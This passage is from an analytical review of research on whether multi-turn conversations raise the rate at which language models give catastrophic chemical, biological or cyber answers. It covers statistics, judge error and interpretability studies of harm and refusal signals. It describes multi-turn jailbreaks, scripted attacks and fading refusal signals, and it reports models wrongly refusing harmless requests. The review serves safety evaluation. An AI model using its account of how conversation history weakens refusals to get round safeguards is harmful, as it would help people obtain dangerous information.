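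But this is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate the pattern. It includes Claude Sonnet 4, and only 1 of that model's 50 conversations went wrong in a typical scenario, so the example is probably unusual for that model at least. Two answers can also differ by chance, and the example doesn't include a count of how often each kind of answer appeared on repeated runs.

Wang and colleagues report seeing the same behaviour with every method they used to sample conversations, but they don't report how often it occurred or any test of the same final questions with and without the earlier turns. They do compare the lower bounds for whole conversations with rates for individual questions, but this doesn't isolate the effect of earlier turns on any one answer.

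One of their other comparisons might look like a substitute. A walk that ends close to the target has a more pointed last question than an ordinary walk, and the paper describes the resulting increase in catastrophic answers as consistent. In cybercrime, all five models in the main table did have higher bounds. The chemistry and biology results are more mixed. Converting the median intervals back into counts makes this easier to see:

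| Model | Catastrophic conversations in 50, walk | Same, walk ending near the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 16 |
| Nova Premier | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.5 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 6 |

(The half is possible because the median of 28 scenarios lies midway between the two in the middle.)

The count rose clearly for two models, rose slightly for Nova Premier, hardly changed for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, and fell for gpt-oss-120b. The fall is small enough to be chance, but gpt-oss-120b may also have treated a more pointed question as dangerous and refused it, as LLaMA3 seems to have done with some of the dialogues in CoSafe. The results for chemistry and biology vary too much between models to be called "consistent".

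Even a consistent increase would have been weak evidence about the effect of context, because the comparison changes both the last question and the conversation before it. A more explicit question would probably get a more specific answer after any conversation, or even with no earlier conversation.

### The judge and the ranking

A Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for chance in which conversations the researchers sampled, but not for errors in labelling them. GPT-4o assigned all the labels, and Wang and colleagues report no check by experts in chemistry or biology, so the judge model's error rate is unknown.

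The effect of such mistakes depends on the true rate. Suppose that the judge model catches every catastrophic conversation but also flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true rate is t, the measured rate is:

measured rate = t + f(1 − t)

If f were 2%, a model that never gave a catastrophic answer would still score 2%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1 in 50, so its result could consist entirely of false alarms. The same error would barely change the highest scores. Even if f were 10%, a measured rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 67%. If the judge model missed some catastrophic answers, the measured rates would be too low, and a careful model's true rate could be above its interval. Labelling mistakes are therefore unlikely to overturn the finding that Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 often gave answers that looked catastrophic, but they could make the exact figures wrong for the two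 models with the lowest rates.

The questions may also be biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large wrote them, and the last two got the worst results when tested. A model might answer more readily when a question is phrased in its own style. Weak safety training is a simpler explanation, and it would also explain why these models were willing to write such questions. Questions written by people, or by a model outside the ranking, would have removed this doubt.

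The most obvious conflict of interest concerns Nova Premier, Amazon's own model. Amazon supported the study with a research gift, and several Amazon employees co-wrote it. One of them, Rahul Gupta, leads work on responsible AI in Amazon's artificial general intelligence organisation, according to *Building trust into AI*, so he helped to test a product whose safety is part of his job. He also co-wrote Amazon's own risk assessment of the model, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, with Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues.

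The paper's main table omits Nova Premier, whose results appear only in box plots in an appendix. In a later article for a general audience, the Amazon researchers among Wang and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier as safer than the other models. They attribute Nova's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that often block potentially unsafe content.

If Nova's guardrails include filters like those many services put around a model, the study compares a protected product with models such as Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download and run without filters. That comparison is fair for someone choosing between services, but it is weak evidence of which model has better safety training. None of this suggests that anyone manipulated the results. The study used the same method for every model, its code is public, and a competitor's model did slightly better than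 Amazon's in chemistry and biology. Still, an outside group should repeat the test before anyone relies on Nova Premier's position in the ranking.

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and the Amazon article describes them as those available at the time. Developers have since released stronger models, some of which, such as Claude Fable 5.2, have separate biology filters. The study's rates can't be used to judge whether these newer models are more or less dangerous, because a more capable model can give more dangerous information when it answers, while better training and filters can make it answer less often. The method can still be used to test them, since it only requires sending a model messages and reading its replies.

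### An earlier measure of conversational effort

Every rate in the study depends on how the researchers sampled the conversations. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) avoided this dependence in an earlier paper, *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, by measuring how much a user has to say before a model gives a harmful answer. They proposed two measures. The first, conversational length, is the total length of the user's messages. In their example, a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and then "What is its population?", for a total of 53 characters, or 424 bits at 8 bits per character.

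The second measure, conversational complexity, counts how much information the user has to supply. In theory this is the length of the shortest description that would reproduce the user's messages, given the conversation up to that point. No program can calculate that exactly, so Burden and colleagues estimate it from the probability p that a language model assigns to each message u_i after the history h_(i−1):

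complexity of message i ≈ −log₂ p(u_i | h_(i−1))

A message with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and a more predictable message has a lower complexity. "What is its population?" is fairly predictable after a mention of Paris, but rather odd as the first message in a conversation. The formula thus reflects how earlier messages let a user ask for something precise in a few ordinary words. The lowest complexity among the conversations that lead to a harmful answer indicates how accessible that answer is. If this minimum is low, a person without much skill could obtain the answer.

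Nobody can search all possible conversations for that minimum, so Burden and colleagues studied about 40,000 existing conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from early Anthropic models. They used a small open model, LLaMA-2 7B, to estimate complexity, and compared the fifth of conversations scored most harmful with the fifth scored least harmful. The harmful conversations tended to be longer and more complex, but the two groups overlapped considerably.

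The study also tested whether length and complexity alone could predict whether a conversation was harmful. The score was the chance that the method ranked a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.82 for a model without safety training, 0.74 and 0.62 for models with two kinds of safety training, and 0.46 for a third kind, where the data included only 22 harmful conversations. Length and complexity therefore predicted harm least well for the models most like those people use today, which had been trained on human ratings or screened for harmful answers.

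Complexity added less to this than one would expect from its definition. In a sample of harmful and harmless conversations, its correlation with length was 0.949, so it probably measured mostly how much the user wrote. The conversations also covered many kinds of harm, not only chemistry and biology, and the measure doesn't account for whether an answer was on target. The link between length and harm also doesn't show that longer conversations cause harmful answers, since people who are getting what they want may keep going.

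## Whether context matters or only the number of attempts

The results in the study by Wang and colleagues could be accurate and still have little to do with context. A five-question conversation gives a model five chances to produce a catastrophic answer instead of one, so longer conversations would produce one more often even if earlier turns had no effect on later answers.

### What repetition alone predicts

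Suppose that each answer has the same probability p of being catastrophic, whatever came before it. Each answer is then safe with probability 1 − p, and all n answers are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is catastrophic is the remainder:

P(at least one in n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, a model will fail at least once in about 41% of five-answer conversations (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41), even if context has no effect. By the same formula, Mistral Large would need to fail on only about 12% of answers to produce the 23 catastrophic conversations in 50 that it had in a typical scenario with ordinary walks.

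Real conversations don't fit the formula exactly. Some questions are riskier than others, but this is easy to account for by multiplying the separate chances of a safe answer, (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), and subtracting the product from 1. Failures can also cluster in certain scenarios, which is harder to account for. Suppose a model fails on 20% of questions in half of the scenarios and never fails in the other half. Its average failure rate is still 10%, but over five answers it fails in 67% of conversations in the first half and none in the second, or about 34% overall, instead of the 41% the formula gives.

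The medical safety test *TAF-MED* (2026) shows this clustering. It covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. A judge model rated 26.4% of first answers, 63.0% of second answers and 53.1% of third answers unsafe. If unsafe answers occurred independently, 87% of the conversations would contain at least one. The actual figure was 71.6%, not far above the minimum possible, 63.0%. But these results pool several models, and differences in their safety would produce some clustering on their own.

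### Two baselines for the catastrophic-answer study

Wang and colleagues compared their certified bounds with two simpler tests. In the first, they sent each of a scenario's 100 questions as an isolated message and calculated the share that produced a catastrophic answer. In the second, they sent the same questions in 20 fixed sequences of five and calculated the share of sequences with at least one catastrophic answer.

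The 28 chemical and biological scenarios, each with four ways of drawing conversations, make 112 test settings. For each baseline, the table gives the number of settings in which the certified lower bound exceeded it by more than 0.05.

| Model | Settings above the single-question rate | Settings above the fixed five-question rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 29 |
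| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 14 |
| Nova Premier | 52 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 1 |

The first column can't isolate the effect of context, because it compares five answers with one. If a model fails on 5% of single questions, repetition alone would produce a catastrophic answer in about 23% of conversations, or roughly 11 in 50. The lower bound for 11 in 50 is 11.5%, so that setting would count towards the total even if earlier turns had no effect on the model's answers.

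The column also depends heavily on how often a model fails overall. A lower bound above 0.05 requires at least 7 catastrophic conversations in 50, so a model that rarely fails can't have a high count, however much context contributes to its failures. The gap between 100 for Mistral Large and 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 probably mostly reflects a difference in general safety.

Nova Premier's count of 52 is odd because it is the highest its medians allow. Its median results were between 1 and 3 catastrophic conversations in 50, so at most 13 of the 28 scenarios could reach 7 under each of the four ways of drawing conversations, for a maximum of 52. Either the model failed often in nearly half of the scenarios and hardly ever in the rest, or one of the paper's tables contains a mistake. If the count is right, the low medians make Nova Premier look safer than it was.

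The fixed sequences are a better baseline because both sides have five answers, and against them most of the advantage disappears. But the fixed sequences also have conversation history, so this comparison removes the effect of extra attempts and much of any effect of context together. It therefore can't show that the number of attempts explains the whole difference between the columns. It tests whether drawing conversations at random finds more failures than using a fixed list. In chemistry and biology, random drawing often didn't find more, at least by the required margin.

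That margin is strict. For 23 conversations in 50, the lower bound is 14 percentage points below the observed rate, so random conversations could be noticeably worse than the fixed ones without being counted as worse. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the fixed sequences did worse. The comparison also favours the random conversations in 28 of the 112 settings, where some questions included jailbreak text and the fixed sequences had none. Those settings could account for nearly all of Mistral Large's 30.

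The researchers acknowledge that the baselines are "not directly comparable", but still conclude that single-turn tests substantially underestimate risk. This is true of the risk over a whole conversation, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to release a model, but the comparison doesn't show why that risk is higher. The researchers could have roughly checked this by putting each scenario's single-question rate into the formula and comparing the prediction with the conversation rate. If conversations had consistently failed more often than predicted, that would have been evidence that context raises the risk. The prediction wouldn't be exact, because walks visit some questions more often than others.

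### Why longer conversations fail more often

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of questions in a conversation, using one randomly chosen scenario. The certified bounds for Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generally rose as conversations got longer, which the researchers attribute to "more opportunities" for a catastrophic answer. This is the repetition argument, and the formula predicts the same pattern. If each answer has a 10% chance of being catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophic answer is 27% over three answers, 41% over five and 65% over ten.

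Mistral Large's bounds changed little because the model was already very unsafe in short conversations. The bounds for gpt-oss-120b also barely moved, which is harder to explain. Independent attempts should have raised them unless the model's failure rate in that scenario was close to zero. Perhaps the model either failed early or not at all, or became more cautious as the conversation continued.

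A better test would look at when the first failure happens. If repetition were the only cause, the chance of a first failure would stay level from turn to turn, or fall because the conversations that have not yet failed tend to be the safer ones, so an increase would need another explanation. In *TAF-MED*, 2,915 conversations had a fully safe first answer. If the first-turn failure rate of 26.4% had continued, at most about 46% of them would have failed in the next two turns, but 61.4% did.

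So repeated attempts with a constant success rate can't explain that result, but the result doesn't prove that the conversation history was responsible. The follow-up messages were different from the first ones, and they may have been more likely to get an unsafe answer even if sent on their own.

Other evidence favours the number of attempts over context as the explanation. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) found that scripted multi-turn attacks succeed about as often as repeated single-turn attempts.

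### When the answer changes subject

Repeating a question gives a user more draws from the same distribution of answers but doesn't change the distribution. In Wang and colleagues' example of context, earlier turns changed what the answers to the same question were about. If that difference persists over many runs, the number of attempts can't explain it, because each comparison involves one answer to one question.

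The condition "over many runs" matters because repeated attempts can also hit the right subject by luck. In the earlier baking example, "How long should I leave it?" had a 10% chance of being about bread, and one remark about kneading raised this to 82%. If a model picks a reading with these probabilities, someone who sends the isolated message in five fresh chats has a 41% chance of getting at least one answer about bread. They would need 17 chats to exceed the 82% chance that the remark gives in a single chat.

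The two routes also leave the user in different positions. After 17 chats, the user has perhaps two answers about bread among many about varnish and beans. Someone who knows they are baking can easily pick out the ones about bread. But when the wrong answers look plausible, finding the useful one takes some knowledge of the subject, and a model's help would matter most to the people who know the least.

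This is a good reply to the claim that context does nothing, but it doesn't show how much of any measured failure rate comes from context. For explicit questions, which already name their subject, context may account for very little of it.

### Four conditions that would settle it

To separate context from repetition, researchers would have to give a model the same final message in several settings and score only the answer to that message. Every setting would get the same number of runs. There are four conditions:

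- **Full history:** the final message after the original conversation.
- **No history:** the final message as an isolated message.
- **Unrelated history:** the final message after an equally long conversation about something else.
- **One message:** the relevant content of the history and the final question, written together as a single message.

Researchers should record the histories in advance so that the model's earlier answers don't vary between runs. They would also have to leave out any history that already contains the harmful answer, because the model might just repeat it.

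| Comparison | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| Full history and no history | The total effect of the conversation |
| Unrelated history and no history | The effect of length, and of having earlier turns at all |
| Full history and unrelated history | The effect of relevant content |
| One message and no history | The effect of the same information without a conversation |
| Full history and one message | The effect of spreading that information over several turns |

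Suppose that 10% of answers are on target with no history, 12% with unrelated history, 82% with the full history, and 86% when the same information is given in one message. Relevant content would then account for 70 of the 72 points that the full history adds, and the length of the history for the other 2. Spreading the information over several turns would have lowered the share by 4 points.

If only the number of attempts matters, all four rates should be the same. If history works by making the question clear, full history and one message should have similar rates, both well above the other two. A much higher rate with full history than with one message would mean something about the conversation itself makes a dangerous answer more likely. Scoring refusals, on-target answers and correctness separately would show which of the three had changed.

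No published study appears to have run all four conditions in chemistry or biology. The closest matched experiment is in cybersecurity, and studies of harmless or general tasks have tested parts of the design.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave nine models 60 requests for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, with ten runs per condition. Models were less likely to answer the same request after first answering an ordinary factual question on the same topic. The answer rate fell in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, but the fall was statistically significant in only seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%.

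This is clear evidence that the number of attempts isn't all that matters, since each run had one scored answer. But the conversation history increased refusals. The requests were already explicit, so the history could do little to clarify them, and refusing to name a bad institution may have little in common with refusing to give dangerous technical help.

Jordan also tested an unrelated first request that the model had usually refused. This request raised the answer rate for two models and significantly lowered it for five. The study had no unrelated harmless turn, so its results don't separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of having just refused. The unrelated history should therefore be an ordinary conversation without refusals.

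Length alone can also change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues added irrelevant text to requests given to AI agents, which are models that can use software tools. With 200,000 tokens of random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half its starting level according to the results section. Both agents also got much worse at harmless tasks, so some of the apparent refusals may have been confusion. The type of text mattered too, since GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmful tasks fell less with coherent text than with random tokens. Five chat turns are far shorter than 200,000 tokens, and the effect of length may be negligible there, but testing this requires a comparison with an unrelated history of equal length.

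*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) is a precedent for the one-message condition, but it works in reverse, splitting a complete instruction into a first message with the general aim and later messages that each add one detail. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's answers in conversations with its own answers to equivalent single messages. *TurnFlow* (2026) tests agents that must keep track of a user's needs. When all the facts came in one message, models could solve many tasks they had consistently failed over several turns, while tasks they had consistently passed were mostly unaffected.

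These results suggest that spreading information over turns often makes answers worse, at least for harmless tasks. A conversation could therefore make a model more likely to address a catastrophic request but less likely to answer it correctly and completely. A single message could still be safer overall, because it puts the whole purpose in one place, where a model or a filter can recognise it more easily.

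An unrelated history may still affect the answer, because models sometimes use irrelevant information. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored facts about a user and then asked questions on other subjects. The median model let the irrelevant facts distort its answer in 53% of cases, although the researchers had searched for cases that would cause this. Using several unrelated histories would reduce the problem.

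The other difficulty is that condensing a conversation into one message changes the wording, which can itself change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. The rewording sometimes changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A difference between the full history and the single message would therefore be weak evidence that context matters unless it appeared across many wordings.

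### Why small rates matter

Careful models fail rarely, so comparing their failure rates takes many runs. With 50 independent runs in each condition, researchers would usually miss a rise from 2% to 4%. They would need about 1,100 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

Rates far below 2% can still matter once a model is widely used. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They equate the chance of at least one harmful answer a day with the expected number, which is 1. The chance is actually 63%, so such a service would still produce a harmful answer on most days. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million would take about three million answers with no harmful ones among them.

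Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. So a test with one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes get a harmful answer.

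The repetition formula also applies to the judge model's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the tested model were perfectly safe. The 74.0% may therefore be too high.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

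Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which was how to predict failures across many different queries. They generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured each query's probability of producing a particular harmful answer. They then extrapolated from the ten highest-scoring queries in a small test to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also found that the combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful answer.

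Their main tests used the probability of one fixed answer as a stand-in for harmful help in general, and assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries. That assumption fails when people adapt their queries to the model's answers.

Both studies used single messages. Angell and colleagues did so because they had limited computing power, and they add that extending their method to live conversations would require a model of how the user would reply. The four conditions don't need such a model, because a recorded history is just a longer input. Importance sampling should therefore work unchanged, and could detect an effect of context that ordinary testing would miss. Suppose history raised the risk of a harmful answer from one in a million to six in a million. A test of 50 conversations would almost certainly find no failures with or without the history, but a service with a million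 such conversations a day would go from about one harmful answer a day to about six.

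## What changes inside the model as a conversation grows

Comparing a model's answers with and without a conversation history can show whether the history makes refusals more common, but not why. For open models, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes as it reads the conversation. These numbers relate to the first factor in the risk formula, the chance that the model answers. If a clearer history makes harm easier for the model to recognise, whether it refuses more often depends on how closely recognition and refusal are linked inside it.

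### Reading a direction

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state depends on all the text before it, so the hidden state of a message's last token can carry information about the whole conversation so far.

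Suppose hidden states had just two numbers, and researchers wanted to know whether those numbers distinguish messages about bread from messages about varnish. The researchers average the hidden states of some bread messages and get (3, 1), then do the same for some varnish messages and get (1, 2). Subtracting the varnish average from the bread average gives (2, −1). This difference of means is called a direction, and it points from varnish towards bread. To score a new message, they multiply the first number in its hidden state by 2 and the second by −1, then add the results, so a hidden state of (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5.

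AUROC, the measure Burden and colleagues used to test predictions of harmful conversations, also shows how well such scores separate two groups. It stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" and is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. If three new bread messages score 5, 3 and 1, and three varnish messages score 2, −1 and −2, the bread message scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

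A high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its hidden states, then check whether its answers change.

The same method works with harmful and harmless requests in place of bread and varnish. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that, in four families of open models, harmful prompts score near zero on such a direction in the early layers, and their scores then rise steadily through the middle layers. Scores for harmless prompts show no steady trend.

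### Recognising harm without refusing

Earlier research had found a single direction that largely controls whether a model refuses, and many people assumed that it also represented harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's message and at the end of the marker that chat software puts after it.

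At the end of the message, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused resembled other harmless ones. After the marker, the hidden states instead grouped by whether the model would refuse.

The two directions also had little in common. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged about 0.1 on Llama 2. For comparison, requests the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

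The best evidence that the harm and refusal directions represent different things comes from steering. Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked whether each could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering along the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

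Recognising harm and refusing are not entirely separate, because the first can lead to the second, though the connection varies between models. Without the added question, steering along the harm direction also made models refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases on Llama 3 but much less often on the other two models.

It is also unclear how often a model recognises harm and answers anyway. The researchers used the harm signal to classify harmful requests that the models had answered. This correctly labelled 93.9% of the requests for Llama 2, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Over 40% of these requests therefore looked harmless in the hidden states of the two newer models, and a failure to recognise harm better explains why the models answered them. All of these tests used single messages.

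### The signal over several turns

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, extended the method to conversations. They used three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and three programs that generate scripted attacks of up to ten turns. They derived their harm directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, matched by topic so that the subtraction would cancel the topic and leave the harm. They tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, chosen to differ from the first set.

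The models read each conversation in four versions:

- the whole conversation up to a given turn
- the current user message alone
- the original request after a number of harmless filler turns
- the whole conversation compressed into one user message

These versions are close to the four conditions that would separate context from repetition, but they don't meet them because their final messages differ. The version with filler turns ends in the original request, while the others end in, or consist of, messages from the scripted attack. The study also measured hidden states, not how often each version got a harmful answer.

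Harm became easier to detect as the conversations went on, particularly in the model's middle and later layers. AUROC was highest with the full history and generally fell when the researchers removed the history or compressed it into one message. The paper shows the scores only in charts, so the order of the versions is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. Small gaps could be due to chance, since an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way with 50 independent cases in each group.

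Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later messages in these conversations may simply be more explicit. That can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the history lowered the score even though the last message was unchanged. A more serious problem is that the direction may partly reflect the style of an attack, since the harmful conversations were scripted attacks and the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues. The direction worked best on conversations from the program it came from and less well on those from the other two, as one would expect if style played a part.

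The study also reports that harm and refusal remained only weakly linked, but its evidence is indirect. Its "refusal" direction is the difference between attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed, according to a score for the final answer. An attack can fail because the model refuses, or because the answer is off target or too incomplete to help, so this direction mixes all three factors in the risk formula. A noisy direction would have a low cosine with almost any other direction, even a harm direction that was closely tied to refusal. The result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding, but supports it less than it seems to.

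### When the model reads its own answer

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in an earlier study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They examined the hidden states of a model's own harmful answer, keeping the answer the same while varying how many of the preceding turns the model read with it. A classifier trained on single exchanges, with 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign pairs of prompts and answers, then labelled each token of the answer as harmful or benign.

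As turns were added, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The sharpest fall usually came with the first added turn. With the whole conversation included, the answer lay closer to the benign examples, although its words had not changed.

Keeping the answer fixed is a strength, because only the conversation history can explain the difference. But the study covers only five conversations and two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had extra training against harmful answers. The researchers chose conversations in which the model had given a harmful answer, so there were no failed attempts for comparison. They suggest that the shift may explain why the model complied, but they didn't test this by changing the hidden states.

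The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Husieva and Alvarez derived their harm directions from hidden states at the end of the user's message, while Bullwinkel and colleagues examined hidden states from the model's answer. A model could represent a request as harmful and then represent its answer as an ordinary continuation of the conversation.

The two studies also used different measures. AUROC depends only on how often harmful messages score higher than harmless ones, while a classifier compares each score with a fixed cut-off. Suppose that the cut-off for harm is 3 and that, early in a conversation, two harmful messages score 4 and 6 and two harmless ones score 2 and 5. Both harmful messages are above the cut-off, and the AUROC is 0.75. If the harmful messages later score 1 and 2 and the harmless ones −2 and −1, the AUROC rises to 1, but all the scores are below the cut-off. Conversation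 history could therefore make harmful messages easier to distinguish from harmless ones while lowering the scores of both. This would produce both studies' results, but neither study tested for it.

The two studies got different results on whether the division into turns matters in itself. Compressing the conversation into one message generally lowered the AUROC in Husieva and Alvarez's study, but made almost no difference in Bullwinkel and colleagues'. The second study used only five conversations, so I would give its result little weight.

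A third study, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), complicates the evidence about answers. It found that models' hidden states often showed signs of harm while the models wrote a harmful answer, even when they had shown little sign of it in the request. The study took its harm direction from the first 32 tokens of answers, instead of using a classifier trained on whole exchanges, and didn't vary the number of turns. Applying this direction to the conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues used would show whether a longer history weakens the signal or the classifier misses it.

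### Directions that change their meaning

The classifier might miss it because the meaning of hidden states can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. After these three exchanges, false answers scored higher than true ones on the same direction. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

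The researchers then built a direction that was robust to this trick and replayed longer conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious. Scores for basic science questions hardly changed, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

A direction derived from single messages may not measure the same thing after five turns, and the change may be largest for the subject under discussion. Husieva and Alvarez partly avoided this problem by deriving one of their harm directions from final turns. The classifier that Bullwinkel and colleagues used was trained only on single exchanges, so it is more likely to have this problem.

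Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations and did not study harmful requests, so their result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute either study. Model size may also matter, since the reversals were somewhat weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and nearly absent in one with 4 billion. It is therefore unclear how far results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters apply to the much larger models most people use.

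### Does the weak link cause the failures?

None of these comparisons shows that a weak link between harm and refusal causes harmful answers. The closest test comes from Chua and colleagues, who developed a training method that makes the harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests. With this training, the average success rate across four kinds of attack fell from 43.0% to 9.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5 7B.

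Most of that improvement doesn't require the link. Ordinary training on the same examples, without connecting the two signals, lowered the rates to 15.7% and 25.7%, which is at least three quarters of the reduction. But it also made Llama refuse 23.9% of harmless requests in a test of questions that merely sound dangerous, up from 10.9%. Training that connected the signals lowered that figure to 3.5%. A stronger link should help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so this is moderately good evidence that the link matters. However, the new method also included a term to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, which may account for part of the difference.

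There is less evidence on how conversation history changes the refusal signal itself. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a refusal-related signal switched on for 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and for 89.5% when one harmless exchange on the same topic came first. The drop is small, and the request after the exchange was still explicit. A slightly weaker signal may not mean fewer refusals, since Jordan's models refused more often after a harmless question on the same topic. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) found that the refusal signal in an 8-billion-parameter model faded almost to zero during scripted multi-turn attacks.

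A long conversation may also change the character that the model adopts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters moved from their usual assistant-like state, again using a difference of means. The further a model had moved on the first turn, the more often its second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. When the researchers changed the hidden states of two of the models to keep them from moving too far, harmful answers to prompts designed to change the model's character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on general tests. This is causal evidence that moving away from the assistant-like state contributes to harmful answers.

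Movement away from the model's usual state probably doesn't explain much of what happens in technical conversations. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models moved a good deal in therapy-like chats and philosophical discussions about AI, but stayed close to their usual state in coding and writing. Technical questions and practical how-to requests tended to keep them there. The study didn't test chemistry, but a conversation about chemistry is more like coding than therapy, so a model that gives a dangerous answer late in one may still be behaving as the helpful assistant it was at the start.

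### Chemical and biological questions

In the earlier worked example, the model could have cancelled the risk added by the conversation history only by refusing nearly every time it recognised what the user wanted. Zhao and colleagues found a weaker link between recognition and refusal, at least in small open models, so a model that infers more clearly what the user wants will not necessarily refuse more firmly.

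It is uncertain whether the link is equally loose for chemistry and biology, because the harm signal may differ by subject. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about harm. It derived directions for 55 kinds of harm and found that a single shared direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among them in all but one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

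The first result is probably more reliable. Shah and colleagues used only ten prompts for each kind of harm and ten ordinary prompts as the safe comparison, so the shared direction may largely reflect how those ordinary prompts differ from everything else. Their classifiers' average accuracy also fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on requests from other collections. If harm signals do vary by subject, a model could reliably recognise fraud or hate speech and still miss a dangerous question about biology.

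*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses data on chemical and biological misuse to test monitors that read a model's activations. But no published study appears to have measured how the harm and refusal signals change over a conversation on these subjects, or to have steered either signal partway through a conversation to see whether the model then refuses.

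## When conversation history makes a model more careful

When conversation history clarifies a request, it can also reveal a reason to refuse it. Suppose someone asks a chat model how to open a locked bathroom door from the outside. The model should answer at once if the earlier messages were about a toddler who has shut herself in, but it should refuse if they were about a housemate who locked the door to get away from the user.

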